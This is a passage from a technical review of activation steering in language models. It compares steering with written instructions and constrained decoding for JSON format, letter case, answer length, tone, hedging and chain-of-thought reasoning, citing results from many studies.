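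This also counts against part of Panahi's explanation, that the vector pushed the model toward "JSON-likeness" without making it follow the rules. A vector built from these pairs should contain little JSON-likeness, whereas Xie's vector, which worked, should contain a lot.

The total shift was also larger, because adding a difference in means at four layers in a row counts much of the same shift four times. Over the four layers, Panahi's lowest strength adds up to about 2, the same as Xie's, and the highest to 20, though this comparison is rough because the two vectors have different lengths. On the fine-tuned models, Panahi tried strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, and validity fell steadily as the strength rose. Panahi did not try negative strengths, although Torop and colleagues' inverted vectors show that a vector can have the opposite of its intended effect.

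Panahi then tested whether steering worked for anything in this set-up, using the same layers and new vectors for formality, technical vocabulary and helpfulness. The first two had no measurable effect. Helpfulness rose from 1.84 to 2.18 on a five-point scale (p = 0.042), but this is weak evidence because it was the best result from several steering strengths, on one of three tasks. Panahi takes it as partial support for the view that steering works for meaning but not syntax. However, steering also failed on formality, which is a matter of style, so the problem may be the set-up, as a half-billion-parameter base model may be hard to steer this way.

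Taking the vector from a different model might help, but Panahi did not try it. Stolfo and colleagues computed format vectors on the instruction-tuned versions of two Gemma models and added them to the corresponding base models. This improved the base models' compliance, and on Gemma-2-2B these vectors worked better than vectors computed on the base model. Qwen2.5-0.5B also has an instruction-tuned version, so the same method could be tried on it.

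### Whether other studies steered for JSON at all

Stolfo and colleagues' results provide less evidence about JSON than their rubric example suggests. Without a written instruction, their search found a useful layer for JSON only on Mistral-7B, so they left JSON requests unsteered on the other three models in the final test. With the instruction in the prompt, the search chose a layer on Phi-3 (layer 6), Gemma-2-2B (layer 13) and Gemma-2-9B (layer 10), but none on Mistral-7B. On Gemma-2-2B, steering at later layers made both the JSON and the text worse.

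The search may have underestimated how well steering works for JSON. To save time, Stolfo and colleagues stopped each answer in the search after 384 tokens, compared with 2,048 in the final test. Stopping early doesn't make a lowercase answer fail, but it makes a JSON object invalid if the last brace is missing, so a layer that produced good but long JSON could have scored zero. This would help explain why they found nothing on Gemma-2-9B, where Xie's steering worked.

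Heyman and Vandeputte steered for JSON on all four models but report only averages over all the format instructions. The evidence that steering alone can produce JSON therefore comes mainly from one model and about 82 requests.

### Can a fixed vector count brackets?

Panahi also argues more generally that a steering vector can't keep track of how many brackets are open or whether the text is inside quotation marks, because the vector is the same at every token. Valid JSON requires this tracking, since whether the next character is valid depends on what came before it. A closing brace is right only if an object is open, and a comma means one thing between fields and another inside a string.

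The argument is correct that the vector can't count brackets, but if the model already can, the vector only needs to switch it to JSON, as the instruction "answer in JSON" does. The base model's 86.8% shows that even a very small model can keep track of simple JSON most of the time, and Xie's result shows that a fixed vector can leave this ability intact.

Constant steering also doesn't erase the information. Suppose h₁ is the activation at a token inside a string and h₂ the activation at a token outside one. After adding the same vector to both, their difference is

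(h₁ + α·v) − (h₂ + α·v) = h₁ − h₂

so whatever distinguished them before is still there at the steered layer. The trouble comes later. In Gemma and Qwen models, each part of a layer rescales the activation before using it, so a very large push makes everything else relatively small. If α·v is three times as long as h and at right angles to it, h shrinks to about 32% of its former share of the length. The model may then lose track of brackets it could follow before.

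Stolfo and colleagues' rule gives every token the same projection onto the steering direction, so it would delete any information about open brackets or strings that lies along that direction. Nobody seems to have tested whether this affects JSON output.

Panahi's sample outputs suggest damage of this sort. The unsteered model wrote the second item as `{"text": "John Doe", "label": "name"}`, and the steered model wrote it as `{text": John Doe, "label: name}`. The steered version keeps the matching braces but drops several quotation marks that the unsteered model placed correctly. The list's final square bracket is missing from both outputs, so steering did not cause that error.

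*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) provides further evidence that models can match brackets. It constructs a transformer by hand that recognises one kind of bracket nested up to two deep, the same depth as Panahi's lists. The first round compares each bracket with its immediate neighbours and marks adjacent pairs as matched. The second round compares each remaining bracket with the nearest unmatched one on either side. For `(()())`, the first round matches the two inner pairs and the second matches the outer pair. The construction proves that this architecture can match brackets to that depth, but not that trained models do it this way.

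*Failure by Interference* (2025) examined how seven trained language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, internally predict the number of closing parentheses a line of code needs. The models have many components that contribute to the answer, some reliable and some not, and errors occurred when the unreliable ones outweighed the reliable ones. Increasing the reliable components' contribution to the final scores raised accuracy from 0% to 100% in some models.

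This partly supports both sides. The models did have sound mechanisms for matching brackets, even when they got every answer wrong. But the paper describes the task as having no clear steering direction, since the right number of parentheses changes with the position, and its method strengthens particular components instead of adding a vector. Panahi is therefore probably right that a fixed vector is a poor way to repair faulty syntax, but probably wrong that it can't switch on a format whose syntax the model already handles.

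A fixed vector fails when different parts of a JSON answer need different steering. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) has a model return an object whose three fields hold two edited versions of a document and an exact copy. Steering has to give each edited version its own behaviour without changing the copy or the JSON syntax. Strengths that depend on the context could do this, but fixed strengths could not because they steer every field in the same way.

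### Lower case, upper case and other instructions

Steering works better for letter case, which makes the same demand of every word. Xie tested both cases on Gemma-2-9B-it, with about 90 requests each:

| | No instruction | Written instruction | Difference in means | Best SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 0% | 80.00% | 95.56% | 92.22% |
| All capitals | 0% | 70.11% | 65.52% | 81.61% |

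For lowercase, both kinds of steering clearly beat the written instruction. For capitals, steering with the difference in means did slightly worse than the instruction, but only by about four answers, which could be chance. The best feature for capitals has a label about rules and restrictions in user agreements. This label may make sense, because user agreements often contain passages in capitals.

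The vectors for lowercase and capitals have a cosine similarity above 0.5, although they have opposite effects. This is probably because both instructions ask for a response in English and then specify the kind of letters. Subtracting the lowercase vector would therefore be a bad way to get capitals.

Stolfo and colleagues also had some of their best results with letter case. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2-2B, steering alone made the output follow the case rules more often than the written instruction alone did. The two studies together cover three models, so lowercase is one of the better-supported uses of steering for format. But Fan and colleagues found uppercase among the hardest of their 150 properties, so success with capitals seems to depend more on the method and model.

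Results for the other instructions varied more. Steering made Phi-3 much better at highlighting parts of its answer with asterisks, which only requires inserting an occasional marker. The models already followed written instructions almost perfectly when asked to add a title or choose one of a few set answers, so steering did not help. When Phi-3 had to divide an answer into sections, steering at the best-scoring layer produced so much repetitive text that the perplexity check ruled that layer out.

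These comparisons are rough because the test has only about a dozen prompts per type of instruction (163 prompts for 13 types). One type is answering in a particular language. When the prompt had no written instruction, Stolfo and colleagues found a useful layer for steering in 17 of 19 languages on Gemma-2-9B, 13 on Phi-3, nine on Gemma-2-2B and seven on Mistral. German, Italian, Portuguese and Russian worked on all four models, while Gujarati and Punjabi worked on none. A vector can't supply a language that the model hardly knows, and the same limitation applies to JSON syntax. Xie tested ten languages on Gemma-2-9B-it and found that single SAE features mostly did about as well as the difference in means.

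Steering with SAE features completely failed to get a particular word into the answer. The ten most active features were nearly the same with and without the instruction, so Xie's selection method found no features to select. Stolfo and colleagues' difference-in-means method worked, perhaps because it doesn't require a separate feature for the word.

### Constrained decoding, step by step

Steering makes valid JSON more likely, while constrained decoding guarantees it unless the output reaches its length limit before the JSON is complete. Constrained decoding leaves the activations unchanged and acts on the final probabilities, blocking every token that would break JSON's syntax just before the software picks the next one.

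Suppose a user asks when Lionel Messi was born and wants an object with one field, "born", containing a whole number. Ignoring optional spaces, the software allows the following:

| Text so far | Allowed next | Forbidden, for example |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` | "Messi was born" |
| `{` | `"born"` | any other field name |
| `{"born"` | `:` | a comma |
| `{"born":` | a digit or a minus sign | "June" |
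| `{"born":1987` | another digit or `}` | a quotation mark |
| `{"born":1987}` | the end of the text | a closing remark |

At each step, the model gives every token a probability p as usual. The software sets the forbidden ones to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

p′(token) = p(token) / (total p of all allowed tokens)

If the model assigned a probability of 0.9 to starting with "Lionel" and only 0.02 to the opening brace, the brace now gets a probability of 1. The model continues from there and may assign a high probability to the rest of the object.

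The software does the counting that Panahi wanted the vector to do. For this object, it only has to track its current row in the table. For JSON with unlimited nesting, it also needs a list of open brackets to determine which one to close next. A single token can contain several characters, such as `"}`, so the software has to check all of them.

A finished answer always has the right form, but the procedure doesn't check whether the year is correct. `{"born":1978}` is just as valid as `{"born":1987}`. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that the answer will finish. If the model reaches its token limit in the middle of a string, the output is invalid even though every token in it was allowed.

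The same approach works for several of the other formats. The software can forbid every token that contains a capital letter to get lowercase text, or every token that contains a comma to avoid commas. For letter case, it is even simpler to convert the finished answer with one line of ordinary code, so the steering results on lowercase are interesting mainly for what they show about steering.

### Panahi's 100%

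After giving up on steering, Panahi wrote a constrained decoder and reported 100% valid JSON on 500 texts. If an output did not parse, a repair program tried to fix it, and if that failed, the code returned an empty list, `[]`. An empty list is valid JSON, so the score would have been 100% however well the decoder worked.

The repair step handled 13.8% of the texts, which Panahi attributes to answers reaching the limit of 512 tokens. The other 86.2% were valid as the model wrote them, compared with 98.0% for the same fine-tuned model without constraints, so by this measure the constraints made the output worse. They may have kept the model from stopping when it otherwise would have, so that answers ran on until they hit the limit. The decoder may also have had bugs, since the code in the post checks only the first character of each token. Where a closing square bracket is allowed, it would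 also accept a token such as `]);`.

| | Without constraints | With constraints and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 98.0% | 100% |
| F1 | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Share of listed items that are right | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| Share of right items found | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| Time per text | 2.5 seconds | 4.6 seconds |

The items the model listed were about as accurate as before, but it found fewer of them, as one would expect if some lists were cut short or replaced with empty ones. Panahi does not report how many texts ended up with an empty list. When someone is searching documents for personal data, an empty list is arguably worse than an error, because it suggests that the documents contain none.

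### What constraints do to the answers

Better-tested decoders avoid some of these problems, but their effect on accuracy still varies. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) compared plain prompting for JSON with constrained decoding on four kinds of data, averaging over many models:

| Data | First attempt: plain | First attempt: constrained | Final: plain | Final: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
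| Users | 94.8% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Order | 81.9% | 78.6% | 81.9% | 83.3% |
| Company | 18.6% | 21.9% | 43.8% | 48.1% |
| Invoice | 90.0% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 95.2% |

Constrained decoding was slightly less accurate on the first attempt in three of the four cases, but its final accuracy was higher in all four. It also used 22% to 48% fewer tokens, counting both prompts and answers. The right format again didn't ensure the right content, since fewer than half of the constrained answers on the company data were correct even at the end.

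Results varied widely around these averages. Weaker models tended to improve, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B most of all. Hermes-4-405B, a much larger model, fell from 92.5% to 35.0% on the first attempt. Because it was already good at JSON, such a large drop looks more like a fault in how the constraints were applied than a general harm from constraints, although the benchmark does not establish this.

Constraints on a model's output can change its answer, as *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) illustrates with an invented example. The correct answer to a maths problem is 89000, and the model is about to write "89,000". JSON numbers can't contain commas, so the software blocks the comma. The model then has to continue from "89" with a different token, and may end up writing 890000. The software checks only one token at a time, so it doesn't account for how blocking the comma affects the rest of the number.

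*Constrained Decoding* (October 2026) finds that such cases don't outweigh the benefits. Constrained decoding consistently did better than unconstrained decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same. This control matters because comparing free prose with constrained JSON changes both the format and the decoding method. Fixing the syntax accounted for only part of the gains. Constraints can also rule out answers that aren't valid for the question and make the model write out its reasoning before it answers. They helped even with plain-text output, in a test where one model reasoned freely and a second, constrained model extracted the answer.

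The results for small models are more mixed. *The Constraint Tax* (May 2026) finds that constraints help when they remove syntax errors without interfering with the model's work on the task. SmolLM2, for example, improved because its JSON was poor without them. In other cases, constraints turned invalid answers into valid but wrong ones, which are harder to catch because a program that would reject an invalid answer and retry will save a valid one to its database.

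In that study, including a field for the model's reasoning improved accuracy, and so did delaying the constraints so that the model could begin its answer without them. Qwen models behaved alike on two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, but SmolLM2's accuracy differed between the two, and some runs failed until the researchers patched SGLang. A reliability figure for constrained decoding therefore applies to a particular combination of model, format and software.

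## Length, tone and direct assertion

Length varies by degree, unlike JSON validity, so it suits an adjustable steering strength. Computing a separate vector for every possible length limit would be impractical. Stolfo and colleagues instead computed one vector for conciseness, from requests with and without instructions such as "The answer should be brief", and another for verbosity. They added the conciseness vector at several fixed strengths, instead of moving each activation to a reference mean.

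They asked Phi-3 for a film plot with a dream, fist fighting and a superpower, at five strengths:

| Strength | Words | Sentences | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 324 | 15 | 22 |
| 5 | 228 | 9 | 25 |
| 10 | 203 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 81 | 3 | 27 |
| 40 | 23 | 1 | 23 |

The word count falls at every step, but unevenly. Raising the strength from 5 to 10 removes 25 words, and raising it from 10 to 20 removes 122. Sentences stay at about 20 to 27 words, so the model shortens its answer mainly by writing fewer of them, although the number of sentences rises at one point from 9 to 10. At strength 40, the model tells the whole plot in one sentence that still includes the dream, the fight and the superpower. These results come from a single prompt, but larger strengths also gave shorter answers across a set of 50 prompts.

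A given steering strength does not correspond to a fixed number of sentences, and the same strength will presumably give different lengths for a film plot and a definition. A user who wants a specific limit therefore still has to write it in the prompt. Stolfo and colleagues tested steering together with written limits on 200 requests, using instructions like "Answer using at most 3 sentences" with limits from one to five. Adding the conciseness vector at strength 20 made the model keep to the limit more often in all five cases. An "at most" limit is easy to meet, however, since any push toward brevity helps and a one-sentence answer passes at every limit. Stolfo and colleagues also report positive results for longer answers and exact lengths.

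### Tone and writing style

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, extended the early work on single prompt pairs to collections of text. Their style vector is the difference in means between texts in one style and texts in all other styles.

They took the texts from restaurant reviews, Reddit comments labelled with six emotions, and Shakespeare alongside modern translations. They steered Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, at layers 18 to 20. They also tried vectors trained one sentence at a time, as Subramani and colleagues had done. Training these vectors took about 150 hours for the reviews alone, whereas recording activations took at most 8 hours per dataset and steered the model more strongly.

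On 49 subjective prompts, such as "Describe a piece of artwork", the tone shifted as intended, but it hardly changed on 50 factual ones, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" Konen and colleagues consider this an advantage, because users probably don't want an angry answer about the Mona Lisa. This result also means that a tone vector needs to be tested on questions whose answers can vary in tone.

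Vectors from the reviews carried the subject of food as well as sentiment. When the model was steered toward positive reviews and asked about a typical family's day in 1980, it described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a dinner with "a great variety of flavours". This is a bit surprising, because both sides of the contrast are restaurant reviews, so the food should have cancelled out. Perhaps satisfied customers write more about the food and dissatisfied ones more about the service. If so, matching the general subject of the two collections is not enough to isolate sentiment.

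Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, try to avoid this problem by running the same text through two versions of a model. For formality, the method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune one small add-on to the model's weights (a LoRA adapter) on formal text and another on informal text. The two collections don't need to match.
2. Run each formal text through the model with and without the formal adapter, and subtract the activations. Do the same for informal texts with the informal adapter, then flip the sign of the result.
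3. Keep only the eight main directions in which these differences vary, and take their geometric median, a kind of average that outliers affect less.
4. Add the resulting vector while the model writes, at layers 18 to 23 in the case of Qwen2.5-7B.

Both runs use the same text, so its content can't directly cause the difference. The adapter could still have learned something about the content of its training texts, so the training also pushes formal and informal texts apart.

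Wang and colleagues tested the method on how difficult an explanation is, with GPT-4.1 scoring answers from 1 to 10. These are the results on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Difficulty when steered to be complex | Difficulty when steered to be simple |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-Steer | 8.42 | 2.77 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, averaged over tokens | 8.00 | 2.85 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, last token only | 5.37 | 4.18 |
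| Causal-Steer, last token only | 4.26 | 4.73 |

Most of the gain comes from averaging over the answer's tokens. With only the last token, Causal-Steer lost control entirely, and its "complex" answers were slightly easier than its "simple" ones. Replacing the geometric median with an ordinary average, or leaving out step 3's reduction to eight directions, changed the scores by less than 0.25. Ye and colleagues likewise found that averaging beat the last token when the source text included an answer. Causal-Steer had a clearer advantage on formality, scoring 8.61 in the formal direction against 6.83 for the averaged version of Contrastive Activation Addition. In the informal direction, the two were close (2.22 and 2.30).

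The score changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength over a wide range. Another method, which blends the weights of two fine-tuned models, stopped working outside the range between the two models. Its answers were about 100 tokens long, like those in its training data, while answers from the other methods were about 500. Its models had therefore learned the length of the training answers as well as their style.

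On Llama-3.1-8B, simpler explanations were less accurate. Causal-Steer reduced difficulty to 1.92 but scored only 4.06 out of 10 for scientific accuracy, while the weight-blending method scored 7.26 for accuracy at a difficulty of 2.96. A score as low as 4.06 suggests actual errors, beyond the omissions any simple explanation requires. Increasing complexity also made the answers more formal, so the control doesn't isolate one style.

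Simple and difficult text are opposites, so pushing a model away from one is a safe way to get the other. When Causal-Steer was trained only on simple answers and applied with its sign flipped, it reached a difficulty of 8.40 on Qwen, almost the same as when it was trained on both simple and difficult text. But reversing ReFT, which also learns its edit by training, produced repetition and made-up content.

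A style can also belong to one person. An existing approach uses the difference in means between a user's own texts and neutral answers that a model writes to the same requests. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, object that much of what people write is boilerplate. They score each token by how much the user's other texts raise its probability:

Δ = log p(token, given the user's other texts) − log p(token, given none)

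They keep the highest-scoring tokens, have a model turn them into a coherent description, and compute the vector from that description. The score doesn't isolate tone, because it also reflects topic. For example, a keen gardener's texts will raise the probability of "tulips".

### What counts as direct assertion

A direct assertion states a claim without hedges, the words that weaken a speaker's commitment to it. "Bournemouth" is a direct answer to a question about England's 29th largest city, and "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" is a hedged one. "Definitely Bournemouth" adds a booster, a word that stresses certainty. Steering for direct assertion should remove hedges without adding boosters.

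The simplest measure is to count hedges and boosters. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "probably", "unclear" and forms of "seem" and "appear" as hedges, and "clearly", "obviously" and "definitely" among the boosters. It ignores a match if any of the three preceding words is a negation such as "not", so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster.

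Word lists miss hedges that apply to a whole sentence. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a long spoken sentence that begins "I think for everyone". A word list classed it as emphatic because of "everyone", while a language model treated the whole sentence as a personal opinion because of "I think".

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define the property by its effect on a listener:

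verbal uncertainty = 1 − Pr(claim, given the answer and the question)

where Pr is the probability a listener would give the claim after hearing the answer. If "maybe Bournemouth" leaves the listener 60% sure, its verbal uncertainty is 0.4. In practice, a judge model assigns the score. People themselves don't agree very well on such judgements. When Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their judge model matched the average opinion better than a typical individual did.

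### Building the reference patterns

The obvious choice is to use plain statements as positive references and hedged versions of them as negative references. A language model can write the hedged versions, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a suitable prompt. It contains an answer, a list of target hedges, and instructions to match the hedges' level of confidence while preserving the answer's meaning. The steering vector is the difference in mean activations between the plain and hedged versions.

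Using the same statement on both sides matters more for direct assertion than for most properties. If the plain statements were mostly true and the hedged ones mostly doubtful, the vector would also contain whatever distinguishes familiar facts from unfamiliar ones. Including false statements in both forms also helps prevent this.

Hedges add words, so the pairs still differ in length and the vector may also make answers shorter. Padding the plain version with something neutral, such as "In answer to your question", can help limit this. Ye and colleagues' results also suggest reading activations just before the answer begins, from prompts that ask for plain or hedged wording. The prompt "don't hedge" could go wrong in the same way as Stolfo and colleagues' prompts that forbade "fish". Computing the vector for hedging and subtracting it avoids that risk.

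Someone should also check that each rewrite changed only the wording. Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings, and between 37.5% and 64% of the outputs differed in certainty from the original. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

### Steering how uncertain an answer sounds

No published study seems to have tried to enforce direct assertion and measured how often the attempt succeeds. Ji and colleagues come closest, but they aimed to make models sound less sure of wrong answers.

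The experiments used three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of short factual questions. A prompt encouraged the models to express uncertainty, and a larger model scored how uncertain each answer sounded. The steering vector is the mean activation at the last token of the questions with the most uncertain answers, minus the same mean for the questions with the most certain answers. In all three models and on all three datasets, adding the vector at the middle and later layers made answers sound more uncertain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A vector from one dataset also worked on the other two.

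Subtracting the vector may therefore make answers more direct, but the result is ambiguous for two reasons. The vector comes from a contrast between different questions, so it may represent not knowing the answer as well as hedging. Also, a refusal such as "I don't know" counts as a very uncertain answer, so a lower average could mean that the model hedged less or that it started guessing where it used to decline. Guessing is likely a large part of the drop, because the researchers note that these models rarely hedge without refusing in their normal output.

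Assertiveness may also involve more than one direction. Tsujimura and Tagade (2025), in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to predict human ratings of assertiveness for 645 texts. The most assertive texts formed two groups in the model's activations, one emotional and one based on evidence and facts. Removing the emotional direction worsened the model's predictions broadly, while removing the logical one mainly affected the logical texts. But only 25 texts were highly assertive, and the test measured predicted ratings instead of generated text, so the study offers little more than a reason to check what a vector for assertiveness contains.

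### Sounding certain and being right

Removing a hedge doesn't make an answer more likely to be true. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It answers 60 plainly and gets 54 right, and it answers 40 with "maybe" and gets 16 right. The plain answers are right 90% of the time, and a reader knows to check the others. If steering removes every "maybe" and changes nothing else, the model still gets 70 right, but the reader can no longer tell which answers to check, and the number of wrong answers that sound certain rises from 6 to 30.

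This assumes that hedges carry information about accuracy, which is only partly true of current models. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports from earlier work that models tend to answer decisively and use few hedges. It also cites a study in which models stated an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of the explanations' quality.

Researchers have studied numerical confidence more closely than hedges. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one linear probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. Both worked reasonably well on Qwen2.5-7B, but their directions had a cosine similarity below 0.04. Steering along the stated-confidence direction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on trivia questions from 48% to 18% or raised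 it to 88%. In these runs the model rated its chances without answering the questions, so its knowledge played no part in the change.

When the model had to solve a problem and state its confidence in the same run, steering for confidence also reduced its accuracy. Steering for direct assertion always acts on the answer itself, so tests of it need to measure accuracy as well as hedging.

A model's stated confidence at least partly tracks whether it will commit to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide separately whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, the rating predicted that decision clearly better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The probability the model gave its chosen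 answer was a better guide to correctness. On Gemma 4, steering along a direction for stated confidence also changed how often the model declined to answer. This is further reason to suspect that steering away from uncertainty produces extra guesses.

Stated confidence and hedging may still be different directions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) built steering vectors for confidence from answers without words like "maybe" or "perhaps", yet the vectors shifted the model's confidence ratings. Results about numeric ratings are therefore only indirect evidence about hedging.

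Some hedges are worth removing. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to withstand peer review. In paragraphs analysing results, GPT-6-astra added 1.30 qualifications per 100 words that nothing in the original supported, compared with 0.04 in the authors' own text. Two PhD students checked its changes against the full papers and found most of these additions redundant. But the model also withdrew 7.9% of the authors' claims, and most of those withdrawals corrected overstatements. A vector that removes cautious wording in general would undo these corrections along with the redundant qualifications.

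In this case there is an easier fix than steering. When the prompt asked only for polishing, the qualifications disappeared.

Other hedges contain information readers need. In one of Belem and colleagues' examples, a radiology report lists lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and a model's paraphrase states it as the cause. A plain answer can also hide a disagreement between sources. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen 0.8B pairs of documents that contradicted each other and instructed it to describe any conflict. When one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, the model answered "1989" as if it were settled. They collected 109 such failures and steered the model toward disclosing the conflict. It did so in 46 cases, but 56 answers stayed one-sided.

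### Matching the wording to the model's uncertainty

Hedging only when the model is likely to be wrong is a better goal than removing every hedge. Ji and colleagues estimate the likelihood of error from semantic uncertainty. They sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. The uncertainty is low if ten answers are all versions of "Bournemouth" and high if they are ten different cities.

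Their method, Mechanistic Uncertainty Calibration, steers answers that a detector flags as probably wrong. It sets the strength from the gap between the two kinds of uncertainty:

α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty, limited to between 0 and a maximum

If the semantic uncertainty is 0.8 and the answer's verbal uncertainty is 0.3, the method adds the uncertainty vector at strength 0.5. The table shows averages over the three sets of questions, before and after steering:

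| Model | Wrong and confident | Wrong in total, after | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Steering reduced confident wrong answers by about 30% on average, and correct answers by one or two points. Every wrong answer was confident before steering, so the second column shows how much of the reduction came from fewer wrong answers and how much from hedging. On Llama-3.1-8B, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 points. Of these, 6.7 came from the model no longer answering wrongly, mostly because it refused, and only 3.4 from the model hedging answers that were still wrong. Mistral shows the same pattern,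 but on Qwen and the larger Llama, hedging accounted for more than half of the reduction.

Random vectors of the same size also helped, so the direction matters less than it first appears. On the easiest questions, from TriviaQA, the random vectors lowered Llama-3.1-8B's confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the real vector lowered them to 19.0%. On the other two sets, the real vector reduced confident errors more than twice as much as the random ones. All the answers were short, so these results don't show how the vector would affect an essay that mixes solid and doubtful claims.

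Because the strength can't go below zero, the method never removes a hedge. Allowing negative values would make direct assertion selective, by removing "maybe" when the model's answers all agree. Ji and colleagues did not test this. Refusals would have to be exempt, because a model that replies "I don't know" ten times out of ten has low semantic uncertainty, since all ten replies mean the same thing. The rule would then push it to answer a question it had been right to decline.

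Miao and Ungar match the model's stated confidence to its accuracy in a similar way. Their probe uses the activation at the end of the question to predict how often the model would answer correctly. They measure how steering strength changes stated confidence on other questions, then pick the strength that should produce the predicted value. The model answers the question in a separate, unsteered run, so the steering can't affect its accuracy.

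On maths problems, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 on Mistral-7B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 on Qwen2.5-7B. Each figure uses the average of 50 stated confidences per question, which would take a lot of compute in ordinary use. Training the probe also requires questions with checkable answers, and many claims that people hedge can't be checked that way.

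## Chain-of-thought reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Getting a model to write one is partly a matter of format, like getting it to write JSON, but it can also change whether the answer is right. A model has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token, so it may fail on a problem with five steps if it has to answer immediately. When it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result, through attention, to compute later tokens.

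### References with and without worked steps

To build the reference patterns, researchers compare prompts that lead to worked steps with prompts that lead to bare answers. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025) uses the same solved problems in both the positive and negative prompts. Suppose a problem asks how many eggs fit in four boxes of six. The positive prompt would give the solution as "Each box holds 6 eggs, so four boxes hold 4 × 6 = 24", and the negative prompt would give only "24". Both prompts then continue with the same new question, and the steering vector is the average difference between them at the last token.

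Xie uses a less controlled contrast. The positive prompt has eight worked examples before the question, while the negative prompt has only the question. The difference therefore also contains the effects of including any examples at all and of using a much longer prompt.

### The vector and the word "First"

Xie steered the base version of Gemma-2-9B on four sets of school maths problems. Problems in one set, GSM8K, take several steps, while most problems in the other three take one or two. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the right number appeared anywhere in the output. In the rows for "First" and "to", Xie started the answer with that word instead of steering.

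| | GSM8K | ASDIV | MAWPS | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22.4 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 64.7 |
| Written instruction | 44.4 | 74.6 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Difference in means | 58.7 | 74.7 | 82.9 | 56.0 |
| "First" | 58.2 | 73.6 | 83.3 | 57.4 |
| Best SAE feature | 52.2 | 76.9 | 85.5 | 70.8 |
| "to" | 51.6 | 76.8 | 85.4 | 68.3 |
| Eight worked examples | 69.7 | 82.7 | 95.3 | 80.6 |

On GSM8K, steering with the difference in means beat the written instruction by 14 points. But the steered answers consistently began with "First", and using that word alone did almost as well, with about seven fewer problems solved out of 1,319. Steering with the SAE feature similarly performed about as well as using the word "to". Across all four sets, each kind of steering scored within 2.5 points of its corresponding word.

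On SVAMP, the difference in means and the word "First" also both lowered accuracy, from 64.7% to 56.0% and 57.4% respectively. Perhaps "First" leads the model to split a one-step problem into unnecessary steps, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. "To" slightly raised accuracy on the same problems, so the SAE feature's large advantage over the difference in means on SVAMP comes mostly from the difference between the words "to" and "First".

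The scoring method slightly inflates the steered scores. When Xie counted only the last number in the output, the difference in means scored 53.4% on GSM8K and "First" scored 53.9%, while the unsteered model stayed at 22.3%. Some of the answers that no longer counted were right but had another number after them. Others may have contained the right number by accident, which is more likely in a longer answer.

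The simplest explanation of these results is that the vector determines the opening word and the model generates the rest of the text from there. The edit's strength also decayed in Xie's setup, so it had little chance to affect later words. For JSON, however, "fastjson" alone did worse than the vector.

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the vector and the word work the same way, because the model could be solving different problems with each. A stronger test would steer the model while forcing it to open with the word it would have used without steering. If accuracy still rose, the vector would have to be doing more than changing the first word. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the vector made answers begin with "If" and reached 13.0% on GSM8K, compared with 16.4% for "If" alone.

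### Vectors trained for correct answers

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, reached a similar result with trained vectors instead of averaged ones. They froze the model's weights, added an adjustable vector at one layer, and had the model attempt each maths problem 16 times. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the vector to make the correct attempts more likely.

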